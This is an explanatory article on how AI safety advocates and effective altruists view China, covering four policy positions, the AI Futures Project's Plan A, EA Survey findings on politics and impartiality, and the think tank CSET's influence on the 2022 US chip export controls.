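# AI safety advocates and China: impartial ethics, the race for an American lead, and chip export controls

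## The people, the terms and four positions on China

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, policy staff, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Its members disagree about China. Some helped shape US export controls, which are government limits on selling technology abroad. Since 2022, these controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Some have argued that the United States must build the most powerful systems before China does, and others want the two governments to slow down together. The dispute is partly ethical because many of these people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that values people's welfare equally wherever they live.

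### The movements and the chips

Effective altruism (EA) took shape in Oxford around 2010, among philosophers and students who wanted to do the most good with limited money and time. At first that mostly meant supporting charities that fight global poverty. The rationalist community formed in the same years around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. Yudkowsky had earlier co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and had argued for years that a machine smarter than people could destroy them. His readers brought that worry to EA, where it became linked with longtermism, the view that influencing the far future for the better is a key moral priority. EA donors began to fund research on the danger, and the largest of them was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Outsiders often treat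 the two groups as one. Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, includes Yudkowsky among well-known effective altruists, although he is the founding figure of rationalism. The guide also separates effective altruists, who fund the work, from "safetyists", who do it. That division doesn't fit everyone, since Holden Karnofsky, who founded Open Philanthropy, now works at the AI developer Anthropic. Some prominent people in AI safety came through neither movement, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

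Chips matter because the rest of AI is easy to move. A model is software, and anyone with a copy can send it abroad in seconds. But training a leading model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a developer's computing power ("compute") limits what it can build. Few firms can supply these chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the manufacturers. Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?* that a single Dutch company makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Most of the chips end up in data centres that are hard to hide because they can use a whole power plant's output. A government can therefore try to hold back a rival by restricting its supply of chips, and two governments can check on each other by counting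 them.

### What moral cosmopolitanism asks

Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that every person's interests count equally, whatever their nationality. Effective altruists took it largely from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that a starving person's distance from the giver makes no moral difference. Under this view, a benefit to an American counts no more than the same benefit to anyone else. The rule is demanding, and even people sympathetic to it depart from it. In *AI 2040*, a policy scenario by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, the US government shares out the profits of AI, giving each American adult $45,000 in 2032 and people elsewhere an average of $1,200. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* describes the gap as a concession to political reality and does not claim that it is fair.

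A cosmopolitan can support a war that saves more people than it kills, so cosmopolitanism differs from pacifism, though people sometimes confuse the two. She counts the deaths on both sides, which raises the bar for starting a war. Equal concern for people does not require equal regard for their governments. Someone who thinks the Chinese Communist Party treats people in China badly can oppose it for their sake, and can criticize Washington on the same grounds.

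A person who values Americans and Chinese equally can still care which government controls AI, and overlooking this is the confusion that matters most for the technology. Such a person can care because, if one state or company gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals, its values and self-restraint would affect everyone alive. Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, makes an argument of this sort in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. He writes that the United States seems more likely than China to make wise use of the "cosmic endowment", the resources of the wider universe. He may be mistaken, but his claim concerns what happens to everyone and gives American interests no extra weight.

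### Four positions

A China hawk is someone who favours confronting or constraining China's government, though many people given the label reject it. "Hawk" and "dove" are too coarse for AI policy because they leave out how fast AI development should go at home. Hausenloy (2025), writing in the magazine *UnHerd*, split Washington's hawks into an "Accelerate America" camp and an "Obstruct China" camp. Two other positions favour different kinds of agreement with Beijing, making four in total.

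**Accelerate to win.** Accelerators want the United States to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, before China does. They would remove whatever slows American developers, from building permits to safety rules, and the most ambitious want a government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Their argument depends on race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one of the two countries must win. Most accelerators are outside the AI safety community. Texas Public Radio classes the investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks as accelerators. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, came close to this position in 2024.

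Marsh describes four ways a race could end badly. Washington could use its lead to impose its will on the world. It could hand control early to AI systems that might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). China could foresee either outcome and escalate, perhaps to war. Or the two sides could make a deal years later, when a hostile build-up has made compliance much harder to check.

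**Deny China chips without accelerating at home.** Denial means slowing a rival by withholding chips, chipmaking equipment or know-how. It appeals to people worried about AI itself because a developer with a larger lead can stop to fix a dangerous system without falling behind. Hausenloy argues that the more an official fears advanced AI, the more they will favour obstruction over acceleration, since it is "no good beating Beijing" if America then loses control of its own machines. This is his reading of Washington and isn't based on a survey, but it fits Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, who in September 2026 called for slower AI development at home and for cutting China off from American AI altogether.

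One position favors a **slowdown by agreement**, in which the United States and China would both hold back AI capabilities and each could verify what the other was doing. Development would continue at a pace that safety research can match. The AI Futures Project is the best-known advocate. Its proposal for a "verified slowdown", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), would have several companies in several countries scaling up slowly.

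**Halt by treaty.** MIRI researchers want the dangerous part of AI development to stop. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that Washington and Beijing lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs and banning some research, possibly for decades, while people keep the safe AI applications they already have. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Two of these researchers, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, had earlier compared four scenarios for AI governance and preferred the one they call "Off Switch and Halt". According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, that scenario depends on the fewest conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has called for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence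 and a treaty with China, is close to this camp.

Denial is compatible with an agreed slowdown, but it is uncertain whether one helps the other. Marsh reasons from what each country gets if there is no deal. If Washington wants an agreement and Beijing is stalling, chip controls make having no deal worse for China and may persuade it to negotiate. If both want an agreement about equally, the controls make racing look safer to the United States, and the agreement may fail in Washington. Controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and they encourage smuggling, which is a problem because inspectors would later have to find every smuggled chip. Marsh is unsure whether the controls do good or harm, but he is more favourable to a compromise in which the United States allows exports of chips that carry verification hardware.

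Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, seems to hold a similar position. A summary of his July 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours Podcast, by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), lists "enforcing or repealing export controls" as useful policy work. Presumably both are listed because either would be better than weakly enforced controls, which encourage smuggling without denying China many chips.

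Acceleration and denial also combine easily, since both widen the gap, but a person can support one without the other. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, opposed calls for a slowdown, and the company has also lobbied against export controls. Acceleration and a slowdown can't happen at the same time. Some people plan to race first and use the lead for safety later, which requires the leader to give up its advantage when it is most valuable.

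A treaty halt rules out acceleration. It has more in common with an agreed slowdown, because both need China's consent and a way to count chips, but they differ on how to use the time. Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting indefinitely: arms control agreements decay (the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years), a cheater with a few hidden chips still makes slow progress, and better hardware eventually lets small laboratories train dangerous systems. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the slowdown would work as written. In comments that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares said the attempt might still produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full shutdown.

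### The AI Futures Project's plans

The AI Futures Project became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between the United States and China ends badly. Its sequel, *AI 2040*, recommends a course called Plan A and is not meant as a forecast. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes Plan A at its simplest as an arms control deal. In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to have companies declare their chips, to send inspectors into each other's data centres and to suspend new training runs. Research resumes in 2030, almost all of it in public. Capabilities pause again in 2035, around the level of the best human experts, and advance towards superintelligence only in 2040.

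The same document sketches the alternatives. Hamamoto reports two sets of estimates from its supplement. In the first, Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the United States attempts a given plan from early 2029. The second is the range that five of the authors gave for the chance of each plan happening. The third column below matches each plan to the nearest of the four positions.

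| Plan | Content | Nearest position | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Odds of happening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, verified slowdown | US–China deal with mutual inspection and open research | Agreed slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B, fight China | Sabotage Chinese AI projects, spend the lead on safety | Denial, taken to an extreme | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | Regulate at home, use measures such as export controls, no sabotage | Denial without acceleration | 45% | 8–25% |
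| C, burn the lead | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | Acceleration, then a brief slowdown | 40% | 10–20% |
| D, race | Near-maximum speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | Acceleration | 25% | 25–50% |
| S, shut it all down | Stop frontier progress for at least a few years | Treaty halt | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and he is grading a plan he helped write. He does stand by ranking A well above B, C and D. If he is right, keeping China behind adds little safety compared with getting its agreement, since he puts C+ only five points above a company acting alone. The odds in the last column are also rough. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)".

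The meanings of the plan letters differ between sources. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks its plans by how much political will each needs. Plan A allows ten years for a careful transition, Plan B a government-secured lead of one to three years, and Plan C a company's lead of two to nine months. Plan D leaves the work to a small team inside a company that mostly does not care about the risk. "Burn the lead" was another name for Plan B in Marsh's post, but it belongs to Plan C in *AI 2040*.

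### Timeline

- January 2019: Georgetown University opens the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, with money from Open Philanthropy.
- 7 October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
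- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness".
- October 2024: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes an "entente" of democracies with a lead in AI.
- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI.
- April 2025: The Trump administration restricts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, as Hausenloy notes.
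- July 2025: The administration reverses course and lets Nvidia resume H20 sales.
- November 2025: Scher and colleagues publish their draft treaty.
- December 2025: Trump says that he will allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to China.
- 9 July 2026: The AI Futures Project releases *AI 2040: Plan A*.
- September 2026: Amodei and other AI chief executives call for a slowdown, Texas Public Radio reports.
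- September 2026: The United States and China agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- 30 September 2026: Kokotajlo testifies before a US Senate subcommittee, Hamamoto notes.
- 10 November 2026: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the two countries expect to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
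- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department tightens controls on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms could use, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.
- 19 November 2026: Xi Jinping asks Trump in Shenzhen for cooperation to keep AI under human control, and Trump rejects "globalist" regulation in a speech there, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.
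- 20 November 2026: Bessent says that both leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

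## What surveys show about effective altruists' values and politics

Kokotajlo and Marsh have published their views on China, but most people in effective altruism have not. The best source on what these people believe is the EA Survey, an online questionnaire that has run in most years since 2014. The research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, who volunteered after appeals on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site) and from the leaders of some local groups. Nobody has a full list of effective altruists, so Rethink Priorities can't check how representative the respondents are, but it suspects that less committed people are under-represented.

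### Political identity

Respondents placed themselves on a left-to-right scale or picked "libertarian" or "other". In 2024, 70% leaned left, 11.9% chose the centre, 7.3% called themselves libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. The skew was slightly stronger in Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, where about 77% leaned left and 2.9% leaned right.

In *Political Viewpoint*, the polling firm YouGov asked 3,288 US adult citizens a similar question in November and December 2024: "In general, how would you describe your own political viewpoint?" The table combines YouGov's three labels on each side, from far left to centre-left and from centre-right to far right. The 2022 figures for the centre, libertarians and "other" were calculated from counts that the survey team released later.

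| Self-description | *EA Survey 2022* | EA Survey 2024 | US adults (YouGov) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning | 77% | 70% | 26% |
| Centre | 8% | 11.9% | 24% |
| Right-leaning | 2.9% | 4.5% | 34% |
| Libertarian | 6% | 7.3% | Not offered |
| Other, or not sure | 7% | 6% | 15% |

The gap is too wide for the different answer options to explain. Age doesn't explain it either, since the median respondent to the 2024 EA Survey was 31 and only 28% of the Americans under 30 in YouGov's sample leaned left. Even among Kamala Harris voters, the share was 61%. Part of the cause may be who hears about the movement. Moss said in a reply to a comment on the 2022 results that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had come across effective altruism.

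The drift towards the centre between 2022 and 2024 is harder to interpret because the number of respondents fell by 42%, from 3,567. One reader suspected that left-wingers had quit the movement over its scandals. The survey team could test this because most respondents had logged in or given an email address. Of the people who called themselves left in 2022, 77% did not reappear in 2024, compared with 73% of the centre-left, 74% of the centre and 85% of the small centre-right group, so the left did not drop out at an unusual rate. Of the left-wing respondents who came back, 27% now chose centre-left. Some of those who did not reappear may still be effective altruists who skipped the survey or used another address.

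"Left" also means different things to different respondents. In 2024 only 34% lived in the United States, with 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 32% in the rest of Europe and 20% elsewhere. It is hard to infer a Dutch respondent's view of the US Commerce Department's chip rules from the label "centre-left". One commenter on *EA Survey 2022* called the whole leftward skew an artifact, arguing that educated city professionals pick "left" to show which group they belong to, while their actual politics are a "technocratic liberalism" that moderate Republicans once shared. Americans also disagree about the labels. When YouGov asked whether "liberal" means someone on the left, 41% answered "always" and 35% "sometimes".

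The sample contains very few people in China. About 7% of respondents in 2024 lived in low- and middle-income countries, and roughly half of those, some 70 people, lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

### Respondents in Washington

About 80 of the 2024 respondents (3.8%) lived in Washington, DC, which ranked third among cities after London (6.7%) and the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7%). Washington's share has risen since the early surveys, apart from a spike in 2015, and Rethink Priorities suggests that a shift towards policy work may be the reason. The trend is rough, because a local organiser can raise a city's share by getting more members to respond.

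About half of the Washington respondents (51%) put themselves in the highest category of engagement with effective altruism, a far larger share than among U.S. respondents as a whole. The people closest to chip policy are therefore unusually committed, but they are so few that their answers barely affect the movement's averages. Some members suspect that Washington staff see China differently from the rest of the movement, but the survey's question about politics is too general to test that.

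### Measures of impartiality

Psychologists have studied more directly whether effective altruists care about distant people. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the general public. On average, the effective altruists reported giving away 15.6% of their income, the organ donors 10.5% and the public 3.7%.

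They also scored highest of the three groups on "expansive altruism", which measures how little a person's concern for others depends on how close they are. In one task, participants chose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger sum for someone else, who was socially close or distant. Organ donors chose the larger sum for the other person most often, followed by effective altruists and then the public. In another task, participants judged people who had passed over someone close to them to do more good for distant strangers. Effective altruists and organ donors both judged these people more favourably than the public did.

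On the Parochial Empathy Scale, however, which covers feelings towards people outside one's own group, Law and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups, though samples of this size can miss a small one. The pattern suggests that effective altruists' impartiality is mostly a principle about whom to help, and that they don't feel unusually warm towards outsiders. The tasks were also about gifts, and participants did not have to decide how to treat the citizens of a rival power whose government they feared, which is closer to the choice that chip controls involve.

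A study in the *Journal of Personality* similarly found that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge were more "morally expansive" than other people, meaning their moral concern extended further, according to Kara-Yakoubian's (2024) summary, *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*. The pledge is a promise to donate at least 10% of income to charity.

The causes that effective altruists prioritize are indirect evidence of their values and politics. About 1,850 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, on a five-step scale from "not any resources" to "top priority". *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan) reports that around 70% put AI risks in the top two steps, and around 70% put global health and poverty there. When respondents divided money between broad areas, they gave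 on average 36.6% to near-term causes that help people, 35% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to animals. The most engaged respondents gave more to longtermist causes (38.9%) and less to near-term human ones (29.6%).

Support for global health fits moral cosmopolitanism well, since most of the people global health charities help live in poor countries. Support for work on AI risk is much weaker evidence of cosmopolitanism. Another commenter on *EA Survey 2022* doubted that a wide moral circle predicts interest in AI safety, because an AI catastrophe would harm a person's own "family, tribe, and nation" as much as anyone else's. If so, a committed nationalist could rate AI risk a top priority for selfish or patriotic reasons. Effective altruists also differ in their concern for the far future. Respondents in 2024 split into two camps over whether effects on the very long run are "the most important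 consideration when it comes to doing good", and the average answer was neutral.

Some polls deal with impartiality between species. CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, polled EA Forum readers and a panel of 14 researchers on a series of statements. In CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 89% of the readers agreed that compassion should be one of the traits alignment work promotes in AI. The readers disagreed most over the statement "Non-human suffering is neglected by the AI safety community". The panel is a poor guide to the field, since by one critic's count about five of its 14 members mainly research animals or digital minds. Answers about animals are also weak evidence of how a person would weigh American against Chinese interests.

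### AI alignment researchers

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, overlap with effective altruists but are less uniformly left-wing. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 55% of the alignment researchers described themselves as politically progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of the effective altruists. Only four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists described themselves as conservative.

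AE Studio also gave both groups a standard moral questionnaire and scored the answers on three factors: "traditionalism" (loyalty, respect for authority and social stability), "compassion" (care and fairness) and "liberty" (freedom from government control). Both groups scored low on traditionalism. Effective altruists scored higher than alignment researchers on compassion and lower on liberty. Traditionalism is the closest these surveys come to measuring patriotism, because it includes loyalty to one's own community. The low scores make national pride an unlikely motive for wanting an American lead, but a person could still want one for strategic reasons.

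More than 60% of the alignment researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", the survey item closest to the policy dispute. That view is hard to reconcile with accelerating to win, but it is compatible with the other three positions on China, including denial.

The sample has a known weakness in how respondents were recruited. AE Studio posted the survey on LessWrong and the EA Forum and promised a $40 charity donation for each eligible response. One respondent, Kai Williams, heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, and took part largely to earn it the donation. Williams was unsure whether the title "alignment researcher" applied. AI Safety Camp was also the most popular choice of charity, picked by 37 researchers, so others may have taken part for the same reason. Williams looked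 through the data and thought that the political answers varied a little between subgroups, so the 55% figure is best treated as approximate.

AE Studio also asked people to predict their own community's answers, and they often predicted badly. The effective altruists expected their peers to rate AI risk at 4.43 out of 5 as a promising cause, but the actual average was 3.84. They expected more than 40% to agree that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but only about a quarter did. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression, including insiders', of what most effective altruists think about China.

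### The missing question about China

The published results of these surveys include no answers about China, export controls or an American lead in AI. The survey most likely to contain one is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, just as the first chip controls took effect, Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals". It also asked for their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes.

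The public announcement does not list the 53 goals. Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate folder and set conditions on sharing them. Export controls may well have been among the goals, but any answers about them would now be old, because respondents gave them before or around the release of ChatGPT and well before the arguments over an AGI Manhattan Project or the H20 chip.

Other surveys are too small or cover the wrong people. *EA politics mini survey results* covers disputes in American politics, but only 17 people answered, including the survey's author. LessWrong has surveyed its readers over the years, and one of those surveys may include a question on China. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI governance. They thought a bilateral agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, though CFR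 called the prospect dim. Most of these experts are outside the AI safety community, and their answer is a forecast, which doesn't show whether they would want such an agreement.

### From values to a China policy

The surveys did not include a direct question about China policy, and knowing that an effective altruist leans left would not help much in guessing which policies they prefer. Administrations of both parties have imposed chip controls, and both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon want AI development to slow down.

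Impartial values don't determine a person's view of chip controls either. Two people who care equally about Americans and Chinese can still disagree about whether the controls make an agreement with Beijing more likely, and measuring their altruism more precisely would not explain the disagreement.

The psychological studies are some evidence against the explanation that effective altruists who favour chip controls do so because they care less about people in China. The evidence is weak because averages from 119 volunteers may not describe the small number of people who work on chip policy. A more useful survey would ask those people, as well as ordinary effective altruists, whether they expect American developers to use a lead to work on safety and whether they think the Chinese government would keep an agreement.

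## The Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the 2022 chip controls

Several people who later worked on American chip policy published their reasoning well before the government imposed the chip controls of October 2022, while they were at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. The socialist magazine Jacobin has accused CSET of steering the Biden administration towards those controls as part of a longtermist campaign against China. CSET's papers are public, so anyone can compare what its staff asked for with what the government did.

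### How CSET began

Open Philanthropy funded CSET's launch in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists later grants of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million in August 2021. The Hewlett Foundation was another backer, and its *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity.

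The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He had also spent years in global health and studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of longtermist research. Open Philanthropy wrote that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at a given cost. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and studied Chinese AI in Beijing. Other founders had conventional security careers. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on arms control at the Pentagon.

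In Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Matheny said demand for policy analysis of AI had grown "much faster than the supply". Open Philanthropy thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents, arms races and first strikes more likely. It hoped that better-informed officials would take those dangers seriously.

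The grant page does not mention chip controls, but it lists preparing staff for "key roles within the policy community" as one of CSET's goals. CSET researchers who later moved into government were therefore doing what the grant was meant to support.

### What the papers asked for

CSET's case for controls began with the machines that make chips. In December 2019, Saif Khan's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* identified photolithography tools, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, as the main choke point in China's supply chain. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones. Chipmakers label each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. Khan estimated that without foreign equipment China's factories would eventually fall back to 90 nanometres at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 or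 less. He stopped short of recommending controls, writing that they might reduce equipment makers' sales or push them to move abroad, and that they risked raising tensions with China, which could retaliate.

Two months later, in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Carrick Flynn (2020) considered each thing the government might restrict. He rejected controls on general-purpose AI software because most of it was already free online and restrictions would drive away foreign researchers. He firmly recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, which he considered a much better target because it is bulky, rare and very hard to copy, and a few democracies make nearly all of it. He wrote that AI chips themselves were "not yet a promising target".

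Flynn objected that if the United States controlled chips, China would respond by making its own. He gave the example of Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, Chinese engineers used a domestic design, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Intel lost the income and China's chip industry gained experience. Flynn reasoned that if China could not buy the equipment to build advanced factories, it would have to keep importing chips, and the exporting countries could then refuse particular buyers.

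*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) turned this into a proposal for joint action. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands would refuse to sell China lithography tools that can make chips at 45 nanometres or below, along with other critical equipment. They would keep selling it finished chips for peaceful commercial use, but not for military use or state surveillance. Khan and Flynn estimated that the equipment controls would cut China's share of the world's chip-factory capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. Weighted by how advanced the chips were, the share would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

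Matheny took the idea to Congress that September. In one sentence of his *Testimony before the House Budget Committee* (Matheny, 2020), he asked for joint controls on chipmaking equipment, citing Khan and Flynn's paper in a footnote. Most of the testimony concerned immigration, research funding and testing AI systems for safety. He told the committee that the United States led the world in AI by most measures and that "imitating China is not a winning strategy".

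*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, January 2021) set out the fullest version. It proposed "presumptive denial" for advanced equipment, certain materials and the software that chip factories need, meaning that officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave them strong grounds to approve it. Khan wanted narrower limits on chips, aimed at uses such as nuclear weapons design and at buyers such as the Chinese military and supercomputing centres, with other commercial sales allowed to continue. He also suggested that Washington could offer to relax controls if China cut its chip subsidies.

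He testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that March. CSET's *Partnerships, Leadership in Linchpin Technologies Are Key to Maintaining the U.S. Edge* quotes him asking senators to "double down" on alliances and openness to foreign talent, and to focus on semiconductors.

Most of the reasons in these papers are ones that any Washington security analyst might have given. Advanced chips help design hypersonic and nuclear weapons. They also power surveillance, and Khan and Flynn hoped that China's dependence on imported chips would give democracies leverage over its treatment of human rights. Flynn warned of "substantial national and global security risks" if democracies lost their lead in AI. Another concern was supply chains, because subsidised Chinese factories could displace American and allied ones.

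Khan and Flynn gave little space to the dangers of AI itself. Khan wrote in 2021 that democratic control of chip production could ensure that new technologies develop "safely and ethically to broadly benefit the world", and he worried that China might start arms races. But Khan's 2019 brief, Flynn's brief and their joint paper make no argument from AGI or from the danger of losing control of an AI system. This omission is weak evidence about what they privately believed, because anyone trying to persuade officials in 2020 would have had good reason to leave AGI out.

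These proposals are compatible with moral cosmopolitanism, at least in principle. Khan and Flynn tried to spare ordinary Chinese chip buyers, and people in China would be the first to benefit from weaker state surveillance. Neither author estimated what the equipment controls would cost Chinese workers or consumers, which an impartial accounting must include.

### The October 2022 rules

The Commerce Department published its rules on 7 October 2022. American companies now needed a licence to sell China AI chips above set limits on computing speed and on the speed of data exchange with other chips. These included Nvidia's two best data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100. The rules also covered parts for Chinese supercomputers, as well as equipment for factories making advanced memory chips or logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, even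 if they supplied no American goods. The Atlantic Council's *US China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023) describes the aim as undercutting China's ability to make advanced chips. In its official explanation, the department said China used supercomputers for surveillance and to design weapons, including nuclear ones.

The limits on chips soon proved easy to design around. Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips that the Commerce Department later judged nearly as good for training AI models. The government widened the rules in October 2023 to cover many more chips, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS 2025).

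The stated goal of American policy had changed just before the rules came out. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in key technologies and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) criticised this change and argued for keeping China dependent on American technology, so that Washington could cut off supplies when it needed to. Khan and Flynn had made a similar proposal in 2020.

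| | CSET papers, 2019–2021 | Policy in autumn 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaking equipment | Refuse licences for advanced tools | Licence needed for tools going to advanced factories, with refusal the norm |
| AI chips | Sell for peaceful commercial use, refuse military and surveillance users | Restrict the most powerful chips for every buyer in China |
| Allies | Act together with Japan and the Netherlands | The United States moved first and negotiated with allies afterwards |
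| Aim | Keep China dependent on imported chips | Keep the largest possible lead |

The equipment rules follow CSET's advice closely. The chip rules depart from it, but less than the table suggests, because Flynn had objected only to chip controls without stronger equipment controls, and the Commerce Department introduced both at once. The chip rules are harder to reconcile with Khan's 2021 advice to permit commercial sales broadly.

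### Jacobin's accusation

Jacob Davis made the case against CSET in two Jacobin articles. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) called longtermists "key players" in Biden's decision to impose the controls. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) said the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. Davis's evidence was that CSET's staff had called for controls, some of them had then joined the administration, and the controls followed.

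Davis is right that the authors repeatedly called for controls on semiconductors, but he treats their proposals and the policy as nearly the same thing. Flynn's brief does argue for tighter controls, as he says, but Davis's first article omits the brief's warning that broad limits on AI chips would probably be "counter productive" unless stronger equipment controls came first.

The government posts are Davis's best evidence. Khan joined the National Security Council in April 2021 as director for technology and national security. Matheny held senior White House posts covering the same subjects in 2021 and 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports this, citing a WIRED report that traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. It names Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Transformer's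 main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate CSET's role.

These jobs gave CSET's former staff a chance to shape the rules, but the public evidence does not show what each of them did. Davis infers Matheny's involvement from his job description, and Matheny had left to run the RAND Corporation by July 2022, three months before the rules appeared. Flynn ran unsuccessfully for Congress that year and was not in the administration. Davis also names Kevin Wolf, who joined CSET in February 2022. Wolf had been the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration from 2010 to 2017, so his expertise and contacts did not come from CSET.

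Not everyone on this list was a longtermist, either. Matheny had worked on existential risk, and Flynn had worked at the same Oxford institute, but Buchanan was a scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft who had joined CSET as a faculty fellow. Having worked at a think tank with longtermist funding is weak evidence that a person holds longtermist views.

Davis gives the wrong date for the main report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called for keeping at least two generations ahead of China in chips. He dates it to 2019, but the commission released it on 1 March 2021, as the Semiconductor Industry Association's *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021) records. The report still came 19 months before the rules, so the correction shortens his timeline but does not change the order of events.

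Effective altruists gave Davis a mixed reception. In the forum discussion *Linkpost Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, one commenter thought there was "something to this", accepted that CSET had been "a major contributor" to the controls, and found the rise in tensions with China "fairly concerning". But the commenter disputed several of the article's claims and rejected the one that the controls had devastated supply chains, since most chip factories at the time had more capacity than orders. Members of the movement argued over their responsibility again in 2024, after a much more aggressive proposal reached Congress.

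### Pressure from elsewhere

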